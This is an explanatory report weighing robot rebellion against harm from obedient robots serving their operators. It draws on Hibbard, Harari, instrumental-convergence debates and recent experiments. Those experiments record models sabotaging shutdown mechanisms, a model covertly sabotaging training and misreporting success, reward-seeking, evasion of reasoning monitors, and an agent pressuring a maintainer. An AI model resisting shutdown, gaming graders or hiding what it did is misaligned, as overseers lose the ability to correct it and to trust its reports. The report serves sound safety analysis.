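# Whether advanced robots are more dangerous because they may rebel or because of the people who control them

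## What the two scenarios claim

Advanced robots could cause a catastrophe in two ways. They could pursue goals that nobody gave them and resist attempts to stop them, or they could do exactly what a few people want while everyone else suffers. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which is more worrying, and the disagreement matters in practice because a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

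An imaginary company owns a city's reservoir and stations five hundred armed robots around it. The company wanted the AI system that controls the robots to keep intruders out, so during training it scored the system by how few people got past the fence. Engineers later arrive to change the software. A changed system might let more people through, which counts as failure by the only measure the system was trained on, so the robots turn the engineers away. They then turn away the company's directors, the police, and the crew sent to repair the pumps. The city loses its water supply, which nobody wanted.

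Now suppose the robots work perfectly. The owner orders them to admit nobody until the city agrees to pay twenty times the old price for water, so they turn back even the police who come with a court order. The taps run dry, as in the first scenario, and residents could not tell from the shortage which of the two had happened. An engineer could tell by examining the robots, because only the disobedient ones have a fault to repair.

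### Misaligned with whom?

In this report, a robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world, together with the AI system that directs it. Most of the relevant experiments and arguments are about the AI system. An operator is any person or organisation that can decide how to build or train a robot or what to order it to do, including makers, owners and commanders. Outsiders are the people the robot affects who have no say in these decisions, such as the whole city in the reservoir example.

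Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals match those of a particular person or group, called the alignment target. The term is unclear unless the target is named. The disobedient guards are misaligned with their owner, while the obedient guards are well aligned with their owner, whose goals conflict with everyone else's. People use "misaligned" for both situations, so two people can agree that misaligned robots are the main danger but mean different things. Using separate terms helps avoid this confusion. Rebellion means robots pursuing goals their operators did not intend and resisting correction, with or without anything like malice. Operator-driven risk is the risk that robots will harm outsiders by doing what their operators want.

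The computer scientist Bill Hibbard put the choice of target into a formula. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book first posted online in 2014, imagines a system that can estimate how much each person *d* in some set *D* would value an outcome *x*. Call that estimate u(d, x). In simplified notation, the system prefers outcomes with a high total

U(x) = Σ c(d) · u(d, x),

where the sum runs over everyone in *D* and the weights c(d) add up to 1. In the version Hibbard favours, *D* takes in every human, all the weights are equal, and an extra adjustment makes a gain count for more when it goes to somebody who is badly off. A system built for private interests might restrict *D* to its owners and weight them by the shares they hold. In the extreme case *D* contains one person, with a weight of 1.

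A system that serves one person can be identical to one that serves everyone, except for the weights its operator assigns to different people. It may estimate human values just as accurately and pursue them just as competently. The formula protects a person with a weight of zero only to the extent that people with positive weights care about them.

Some cases fall between the two scenarios. Hibbard imagines a corporation, Omniscience, that supplies everyone with a talking electronic companion. Its central AI system builds a model of society too complex for any human to follow, and the chief executive, unable to guide the system in detail, tells it to maximise profits. The system will then kill or steal if it finds a profitable way to do so without legal consequences. That would carry out the executive's order, though presumably not in a way the executive intended. The definitions above suggest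 classifying such a case by what happens once the executive finds out. The harm is operator-driven if the executive learns of the deaths and leaves the order in place, and it is rebellion if the executive tries to withdraw the order and the system prevents it.

### What robots can do now

Today's robots are very uneven in what they can do. On November 10, 2026, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced a model that turns camera images and worded instructions into movement. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the laboratory's most capable model of this kind. A humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bins on working Mercedes-Benz production lines and sorted them with 96% success, though the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts that covers. General-purpose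 language models, like those behind chatbots, can also drive robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several of them a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, but 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher put only five dishes in the rack, and no model got a single item of laundry to stay in the washing machine.

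Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that relative robot capabilities, as measured by its index, rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the twelve months before. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits somewhat from excitement about robots, but the direction fits the other results. Patrolling a fence also requires less manual dexterity than doing laundry.

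### From revolt to by-product

The idea of robot rebellion is as old as the word "robot". Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920 and first staged in January 1921, introduced the word to English from a Czech word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are manufactured workers, closer to clones than to metal machines, who rise against their owners and wipe out humankind. An essay in the Australian magazine Overland describes them as a synthetic underclass and argues that Hollywood can still hardly imagine a robot that doesn't secretly want to overthrow its master.

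The motive for this sort of revolt is sometimes malice, or a fault that makes the robot act as if it were malicious, but often it is mistreatment. The philosophy blog post *Sci Fi AI Avoiding the Robot Rebellion* (2024) counts mistreatment as one of the two usual motives in fiction, and adds that robots who rebel over it could be justified. People dream of a servant with a mind equal to their own, but a being with such a mind would seem to have a claim not to be a servant.

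Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround* introduced the Three Laws of Robotics, the best-known safeguard in fiction. A robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. The order of the laws matters to both scenarios, since an Asimov robot at the reservoir would have disobeyed an owner who was withholding water from a city. Hibbard objects that a robot may be unable to satisfy rules of this type. For example, a robot that must neither kill nor allow killing has no permitted action if the only way to save a victim is to kill the hitman.

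In the modern version of the rebellion argument, a machine harms people as a by-product of pursuing its goal, without any grievance or hatred. Hibbard takes an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about this kind of danger in 2001. In it, a machine's only goal is to play chess as well as possible. More computing power means better chess, so a capable enough machine might take apart human infrastructure and human bodies and use the matter to enlarge its circuits. If a rival chess machine could beat it, it might calculate that the simplest course is to smash the rival. The machine would harm people because its instructions covered only chess and left out everything else that people care about.

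Kind treatment would prevent the revolt in *R.U.R.*, and building robots without feelings might too. Neither would stop the chess machine, which has no feelings, so a sceptic needs a different argument against that scenario. Whether real AI systems would seek power in this way, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, is a separate and largely empirical question.

### The case for fearing obedience

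Hibbard takes the chess machine seriously and spends most of his book on designs meant to prevent it. But when he discusses politics, he says "the more likely threat" is AI that helps a small group gain power over everyone else, rather than Hollywood's picture of AI against humanity.

Armies and traders already use AI against one another, and an AI system used in a contest will choose actions that make one side win and the other lose. Hibbard adds that a first-rate mind now comes mostly from genetic luck, so a person of modest origins may have one. Once money can buy intelligence, either as a machine or as an enhancement to the buyer's own brain, the rich can use it to get richer and then buy more, and the gap between the best minds and average ones grows far wider than it has ever been. With robot soldiers, a ruling group would also no longer need the cooperation of citizens serving as soldiers.

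Hibbard goes further in places and writes that "the greatest risks of AI are political rather than technical." This claim depends on Hibbard's stated belief that researchers will solve the technical problems, but the book offers little evidence that they will. Its proposed design combines eight components, and Hibbard concedes that a proposal so complex probably contains errors and that the prospects of proving it ethical are very low. These concessions are good reason to doubt that the political risks are greater than the technical ones.

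The best-known version of the argument comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Harari (2018) argues that we should fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel," whereas many people fear it because they do not trust it to remain obedient. He thinks AI will almost certainly help the already powerful to consolidate their power. The essay is about AI in general, but Harari's book of the same year, *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, applies the argument to robots in war. Robots have no emotions, so they could keep strictly to a military code that frightened or vengeful soldiers break. On this view, robot soldiers would not have committed the My Lai massacre, in which American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers in 1968. But robots would follow a cruel code just as reliably, and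 a dictator with such an army would never need to fear that the soldiers will refuse.

Harari's reason for expecting robots to obey does not fully support that conclusion. Harari links rebellion to consciousness, as in science fiction where computers wake up and then try to kill everyone, and sees no particular reason to think that growing intelligence will bring consciousness with it. That may well be right, and it answers the worry about robots like those in *R.U.R.*, but not the worry about the chess machine, because a badly specified goal can do damage without consciousness. Harari gives good grounds for the narrower claim that obedient machines can strengthen tyrants, and limits the prediction about sentient machines to "the coming decades".

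One of the essay's examples describes a harm that fits neither scenario. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer in the West Bank posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning". Facebook's translation software misread the Arabic as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested the man, releasing him once they realised the mistake. The software neither rebelled nor did what anyone wanted. Its error led to an arrest because a security force was acting on the output. Accidents like this will happen under any operator, but how much harm they do depends a good deal on what the operator is using the machine for.

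Harari's 2018 essay called AI a tool and a weapon, but *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, treats it as an agent able to make its own decisions. The book's account of Myanmar, as related in Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, resembles the chess machine on a small scale. Facebook's engineers built algorithms to hold people's attention and so earn advertising revenue. Angry material held attention best, and the promotion of extremist voices inflamed a pogrom against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. *Nexus* still warns of digital totalitarianism, in which machines serve rulers well, but it no longer treats obedience as the only danger. The title of Noema's interview with Harari, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, reflects the same change.

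### Three meanings of "main risk"

Part of the dispute is about what "the main risk" means. It may mean the risk that is most likely to happen, the one that would do the most harm if it happened, or the one that most needs extra effort now. These can be different risks.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an operator-driven catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would cause 100 units of harm, while a rebellion has a 2% chance and would cause 1,000. The operator-driven catastrophe is five times as likely, but the rebellion would be ten times as bad and has twice the expected harm, since 2% of 1,000 is 20 and 10% of 100 is 10. Suppose also that a million dollars could lower either the chance of an operator-driven catastrophe from 10% to 9% or the chance of rebellion from 2% to 1.95%. The first option would prevent one unit of expected harm and the second only half a unit, so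 the money should go to the operator-driven risk, even though rebellion is the larger danger in both severity and expected harm. The answer can change if more or fewer people already work on either problem, or if either is easier or harder to reduce, even when the dangers themselves stay the same.

Hibbard's "more likely threat" is a claim about probability. "The greatest risks" sounds like a claim about size, which he does not argue for separately. The future he thinks most probable is fairly mild. Ordinary people can no longer compete or take part in the decisions that matter, but the most intelligent look after their physical needs out of compassion, and they get what he calls "really great bread and circuses". Many people would disagree about whether that is a catastrophe, and it is hard to compare with human extinction. Harari's 2018 claim is also about probability. Neither writer argues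 that a rebellion would be the smaller disaster if it happened, or tries to work out where additional money would do the most good.

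## How a robot rebellion could happen

The robot guards at the imaginary reservoir could cut off a city's water and stop the engineers from finishing their work only because five conditions held at once. Training had given the guards a goal that the company did not intend. They could plan, so they treated a software update as a threat to that goal. Staying in operation, unchanged, helped them achieve the goal. The people responsible for them could not correct them in time. Finally, there were five hundred guards, and they were armed.

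A revolt against a whole country, or against everyone, would need the same conditions on a larger scale. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the five conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. To use invented numbers, if each probability were 50%, the product would be about 3%, and if each were 80%, it would be about 33%. People who disagree moderately about each condition can therefore disagree widely about the overall probability.

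### A goal that nobody intended

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them line by line. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The scores usually depend on behaviour alone, so a system that does the right thing for the wrong reason scores just as well. One game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

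An AI system may learn to do whatever it believes the grader will score highly, even where its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and tests for it. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a system that follows its developers' intentions act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

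The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, therefore drove the two apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and similar documents. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences. For any behaviour f, the researchers then compared how often the two copies showed it:

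gap = R(grader wants f, leaders want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leaders want f),

where R is the rate of f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, they first tried the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks it identified the right one each time.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish its job only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described a grader that rewards honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.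 Later versions were also more likely to follow the grader's preferences on trivial coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks.

These versions lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models, so the figures do not describe a product, and pleasing a grader is not much like plotting a revolt. But the experiment does support the start of the chain. Ordinary training can produce a goal that the developers did not choose, and more training can strengthen it. A system with this goal has no particular reason to behave well once it believes that no grader is checking, or that it can fool the one that is. (An insider could also plant a hidden goal on purpose, but a robot that secretly serves somebody is an operator-driven danger.)

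The usual remedy is to train the system on more varied cases until pursuing the wrong goal lowers its score. If developers move the coin around, for example, always running to the right no longer earns a high score. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this is enough to correct reward-seeking, because a system that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new cases too. Developers can also measure reward-seeking throughout training and repair graders that reward things nobody wants, since each mismatch between the score and the intention pushes the system further from the intention.

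### Why a planner would resist shutdown

A machine with a strange goal is merely faulty unless it can plan, which means working backwards from the goal to the steps that would achieve it, as the chess machine did when it sought more computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the idea, known as instrumental convergence, that some steps help with almost any goal. *Misalignment or misuse* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that a system able to dominate humanity would have a reason to do so under a wide range of goals, because afterwards nobody could interfere.

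A toy example with invented numbers shows how the reasoning works on a small scale. A robot has a task that is worth 10 to it, and there is a 30% chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes. If it does nothing about this, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it resists, and resistance always works, it gets the full 10 minus the expected cost of resisting, c. Resisting pays when

10 − c > 7, that is, when c < 3.

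Suppose a robot's task is worth V to it, and it has a probability p of being shut down before it finishes. If resisting would certainly prevent the shutdown, the robot has reason to resist as long as it expects to lose less than p × V by doing so. Those losses include effort, damage, and whatever people will do to the robot if they catch it. If resistance works only half the time, the limit is halved. The calculation is the same whether the task is killing people or sorting library books.

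A robot with a different goal might first rule out every action that disobeys or obstructs a shutdown command, and only then choose the remaining action that is best for the task. This robot would never compare 10 − c with 7, so it would comply even if resisting carried no penalty and the task were worth a million.

A penalty for disobedience gives less protection than a strict priority. If the chance of shutdown is 30%, a robot that faces a penalty of 100 for disobeying will comply when its task is worth 10. But when the task is worth 1,000, resisting shutdown brings an expected gain of 300, so the robot will accept the penalty. The priority must also rule out obstructing shutdown commands, because a robot that only has to obey them could lock the control room to prevent people from giving them. Even a well-worded priority helps only if training instils it, and a reward-seeking robot might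 learn to respect it only where it expects somebody to check.

### Do most goals call for extreme power?

A robot that protects its off switch is still a long way from one that seizes the electricity grid. The philosopher Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, denies that most goals would take it that far. Bostrom's argument needs the claim that extreme resources "promote" almost any goal. The natural reading is that they make success more likely, but Sharadin points out that this leaves open what to compare them with. The comparison cannot always be with doing nothing. A job applicant may be certain to get the post so long as they do nothing at all, and then doing nothing clearly promotes their goal. Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative every time:

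doing A rather than B promotes goal G if and only if P(G | A) > P(G | B).

On this definition, gathering extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but that is dangerous only if the robot has no option in between. Sharadin compares this to a man named Brett, who has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison. Nearly everyone has the same reason, and it is no reason to avoid Brett, because he can usually eat something else. A reason to gather extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but for many goals the extra resources make no difference. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

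Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure", which, unlike "have fun tonight", has no limits in time or space. Extreme power is plausibly more useful than moderate power for pursuing such a goal. They add that a vastly superior system might need so little effort to disempower humanity that the effort would not deter it. A system with enough capacity could also do its task directly and gather power on the side, even if gathering power were the less effective method. Similarly, drinking water may be the most important thing a person does to stay alive, but people look after their health in other ways too.

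Sharadin seems right that the argument does not work for every goal, and anyone who replies by appealing to open-ended goals in effect accepts this. The remaining disagreement is an empirical one about whether robots will end up with goals that come to an end, such as delivering forty parcels by six o'clock, or with open-ended ones, such as increasing a company's market share.

The objection is also weaker against the claim that robots would resist shutdown than against the claim that they would try to conquer the world. In the toy example, resisting shutdown raises the robot's chance of finishing its task from 70% to 100%, so it promotes the goal by Sharadin's own definition, even if the goal is only to buy gum. Such a robot has a reason to stop someone from pressing its off button, but much less reason to take over a power station, unless doing so removes some remaining risk of shutdown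 and barely interferes with its task.

A separate dispute is whether a rational system would defend its goal against change, as the reservoir guards did when the engineers arrived. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that being rational about means does not require a system to preserve its goals. If that is correct, the standard prediction that powerful AI will protect its goals loses its support. The argument would not settle whether a robot would resist being switched off, since a robot without power makes no progress on its current goal.

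Another doubt is whether a robot would plan toward an overall goal. Some reinforcement learning strengthens associations between situations and the actions that led to reward in them. A system trained this way may have no such goal, only rules of thumb that different situations trigger and that sometimes conflict, much like a person's habits. The reward shaped these rules, but the system does not pursue the reward, and it might never pursue power without limit either.

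Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that training of this sort can still produce planning inside the network, because planning is an unusually flexible way to solve problems. They expect any system as capable as a human to plan. Learned habits can also be dangerous, because training keeps useful habits and gaining resources is often useful. They suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do it securely, and that in some of them the wish may come more from learned habits than from a plan. They also compare a misaligned superhuman system to aliens about to land with the power to enslave everyone. Not knowing what the aliens wanted would be alarming even if every theory about their motives were wrong.

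They claim only that the argument for power-seeking is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. They also accept that systems with bounded goals, or with no consistent goal, may be less likely to seek extreme power. Developers could therefore give robots tasks that end and leave out planning where a job does not need it. But customers will pay more for a robot that can work out for itself what to do next, so developers have a commercial reason not to do this.

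### What happens when people try to switch AI systems off

In a simplified model, a robot resists shutdown when resisting has little downside, and in laboratory tests it usually has almost none. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, published in February 2026, tested for such resistance in a physical robot. A language model directed a robot dog on patrol around a room, using the dog's camera and sending it movement commands. A big red button in the room was labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN". After seeing a person press it, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the code that would carry it out. It did so in 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in the simulation.

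Ten trials are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and it could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. How the model resisted is more informative. The button took effect only on the dog's next action, through software that the model was able to edit. If the button had cut the battery directly, there would have been no software for the model to edit.

Palisade's larger experiments took place entirely on computers. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had a simple task to complete and a shutdown mechanism that could stop it partway through. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task. Some did so up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The models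 were also less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Operators would normally put a safety rule there.

The 97% figure is the highest in a very wide range. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an instruction in the user's message reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. The paper suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models could be evidence against widespread resistance.

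Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examines why a model would resist shutdown. Its interpretability team rebuilt one of Palisade's tests, in which a model works through maths problems until a message warns that asking for the next problem will shut down its machine. The team counted the model as failing to comply if it did anything other than immediately ask for the next problem, even if it was only trying to save its answers. They varied what they told Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 trials of each version.

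| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 trials each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths. The team concluded that the models had two conflicting instructions with no clear priority between them, and that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. Gemini also often treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle. It raised this possibility in 89% of the cases where it failed to comply despite the advance warning.

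The most effective instruction puts the strict priority from the toy example into words, but the exact wording seems to matter a great deal. In *shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade had already tried a similar prompt, which placed shutdown above "literally any other instruction". It reduced the resistance without eliminating it. When the DeepMind team ran Palisade's prompts in its own version of the test, they again worked less well than the team's instruction. The team does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere.

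A commenter on the DeepMind post drew a different lesson, arguing that the models' reasoning does take into account that avoiding shutdown helps with their task, but that explicit instructions outweigh this for now. On this view, operators can correct each bad behaviour with another instruction, but they cannot list every bad behaviour in advance. One of the researchers replied that the goal of finishing a particular task explains the results without any general drive towards self-preservation. The commenter saw no real difference, since a system that applied the same reasoning to more tasks would end up with general self-preservation. Both accounts fit the results. They would predict different behaviour only in situations that no instruction covers, which are the ones that matter for a revolt.

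Newer and more realistic tests find much lower rates of non-compliance with shutdown requests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) adds these requests to ordinary programming work, with a signature that lets the model check that they are genuine. Across seven models, non-compliance was 0.8% on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks, which a model carries out by typing commands, and 1.4% when the requests were inserted into records of real developers' sessions. Three models accounted for most of the non-compliance. Qwen failed to comply in 0.9% of the software repairs and 11.7% of the command-line tasks, DeepSeek in 3.6% and 8.5%, and Kimi in 0.3% and 3.9%. The other four stayed at or below 1.1% on both.

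Behaviour that varies this much between similar jobs looks more like a set of habits triggered by particular situations than the pursuit of one steady goal. This supports those who doubt that robots would seek power, but it also means that good behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another. A low rate of bad behaviour matters more in a large fleet than in a single robot. If robots refused 1% of shutdown requests, a million requests would result in ten thousand refusals.

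### Getting past the people in charge

When a model openly ignores a shutdown request, its operators know that something is wrong. A rebellion could succeed only if they found out too late, so covert behaviour deserves more attention than open refusal.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested for rebellion in a simulated AI company. The model under test was the main research agent on a project to remove certain internal features from another model. According to the files it could read, it had already objected to the next experiment, and the project leader had overruled it and restricted its right to post. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

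Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. In one, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. Instead, it put a file of zeros where the training program would look for its data, so the training ran for three hours and changed nothing that mattered. It then reported success, and admitted the substitution only after the project leader asked specific questions about what the run had used. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs combined, but most sometimes interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

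The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one other model, so the rates cannot be used to rank the companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Still, a system that considers how its overseers will react and chooses its method accordingly is planning in the sense that the chain requires. At least one related incident has happened outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues recount how the maintainer of a widely used software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

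Companies also monitor the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. In a safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers instructed them to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra set off about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks.

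OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within what the user had authorised and the other on reporting its own actions truthfully.

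In this case oversight worked, because OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model. The episode also shows that alignment does not improve steadily from one version to the next. Developers learn more from a failed safety test than from a passed one. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker may do well on alignment tests because it aims for the tester's approval, so developers cannot use a good score to tell it apart from a system that is safe when nobody is checking.

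Operators can also pause work before they know exactly what is wrong. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and tighten its alignment standards, and it held back some larger training runs for longer. Pausing is easiest before anyone relies on the system, and a two-week pause would be much harder in a city whose hospitals and water supply run on robots.

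### Electricity, spare parts and factories

All but one of these tests took place on computers, and the exception used one robot dog in one room. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that are often conflated: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, some future systems will do so, and some will do so even where this would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiments establish the first claim and make the second plausible. The third would be true only if a system could withstand everything people would do to stop it, which no shutdown test measures.

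Rebel robots would soon need power, repairs and replacements. A walking robot runs for a few hours on a charge, so it needs a working grid or its own generators, and the AI system that directs it needs a data centre with power and cooling. Motors and joints also wear out. If nobody repaired the five hundred reservoir guards and 2% of those still working broke down each month, about 390 would be working after a year and about 240 after three years. To replace them, the rebels would need chip plants, motor factories, mines and transport, all of which depend today on large numbers of human workers. The models that could not keep laundry inside a simulated washing machine in Artificial Analysis's test are far from being able to do the physical work of a supply chain.

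A system without robots of its own could pay, deceive or threaten people into doing physical work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that until capable robots exist, a very intelligent system would act through humans or through simpler remote-controlled machines such as drones. It might also break into machines that other people built instead of building its own. According to Campus Technology, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk.

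A robot could also wait to rebel until it depends less on people. In the toy example, the robot resists only if its expected loss is below the limit, and a system that needs human electricians and mechanics would lose an enormous amount by revolting early. That loss shrinks as operators automate power stations, repair shops and factories, which they have ordinary commercial reasons to do. Physical dependence is therefore good evidence that robots could not overthrow humanity soon, but weak evidence about a time when robots maintain other robots. It would also give a robot that plans ahead a reason to behave well until then.

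A robot revolt could kill people even if it were brief. Robots guarding a reservoir could keep control of its pumps for a week without a chip factory. Robots' dependence on such factories would defeat a permanent takeover, but it might not prevent a local disaster. If a single AI system directed robots in many cities, the same fault could appear in all of them and cause many local disasters at once.

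Operators could make a robot rebellion much less likely with fairly ordinary engineering. They could fit off switches that cut the power without going through the robot's software, keep charging stations under separate control, and train enough people to run the pumps by hand. They could also use different AI systems for the guards, the repair crews and the power supply, so that a fault in one would not automatically spread to the others. But separate systems cost more to buy and maintain than a single one.

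## Why operators choose robots that serve some people and not others

A robot rebellion begins with a mistake in training, but the obedient guards at the imaginary reservoir, who held back a city's water until it paid twenty times the old price, worked exactly as their owner wanted. That owner was unusually greedy, but ordinary decisions about what to build and buy can also harm outsiders, even when the people who make them wish the outsiders well.

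Suppose a company wants robots to guard its reservoir and a supplier offers two designs. Design X patrols the company's land and the public road outside the fence. It stops and films everyone who passes, which catches more thieves but causes residents and shopkeepers considerable delays, lost trade and loss of privacy. Design Y stays inside the fence. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

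| | Gain to the operator | Loss to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design X | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Design Y | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The company buys X because it gets 10 from X and only 8 from Y, although everyone together would be 13 better off with Y. The residents would gain by paying the company 3 to choose Y. But thousands of people would have to organise the payment, and each would prefer that the others pay.

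Economists call the loss of 15 an externality. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply the term to any effect an AI system has on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it takes account of everyone it affects. Design X is directly aligned but socially misaligned. They don't conclude that externalities should always be zero. If X earned the company 40, its benefits would far outweigh the residents' losses, and a society might reasonably want it.

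A little concern for the residents would change the company's choice. If the company counts each dollar they lose as *w* dollars of its own, X is worth 10 − 15*w* to it, and Y is the better buy once

10 − 15*w* < 8, that is, when *w* > 2/15, or about 0.13.

So a company that cares about a stranger's dollar 13% as much as its own would choose Y. But if X earned 20, the company would have to care 80% as much to choose Y. Mild goodwill therefore protects outsiders only when harming them brings in little extra money.

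### From the training laboratory to the control room

The company's purchase is only one of four stages that shape how a robot behaves. First, the maker decides what to train the robot to do. The buyer then specifies the product it wants, competition determines which products stay on sale, and whoever controls the robot gives it orders.

Makers train robots to do what paying customers want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that AI companies have an incentive to align systems closely with their users, since this raises the price users will pay, even if it weakens the safeguards against misuse. Companies, developers and nations also have an incentive to favour themselves. A passing pedestrian pays the maker nothing, so training takes the pedestrian's interests into account only if somebody deliberately includes them. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation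 system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system does this job, but it also sharply increases political polarisation, which Mark didn't intend. When he finds out, he leaves the system as it is.

People give pedestrians' lives much less weight when choosing a self-driving car to buy than when judging which cars they approve of. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) describes surveys about cars that face an unavoidable crash. One question asked people to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to buy a car that minimises deaths, even if this meant sacrificing them and a family member riding with them. They also rated a car that protects its passengers even if it kills 10 or 20 pedestrians. People praised the cars that minimise deaths and were glad to have them on the road, but did not want to buy one.

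Buyers may resist a law requiring every autonomous car to sacrifice its passengers to save others. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) reports that respondents in a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues disapproved of such laws and would be less willing to buy a car under them. The respondents were answering about imaginary crashes, and real buyers may behave differently. Still, car buyers have more reason to protect outsiders than the owner of a reservoir does, because nearly every driver is sometimes a pedestrian, while the reservoir's owner may never be among the people its fence keeps out.

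Competition can push products further in the same direction. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated markets, elections and social media in which language models competed for an audience's approval, then tuned the models to win it.

| Contest | Gain from tuning | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
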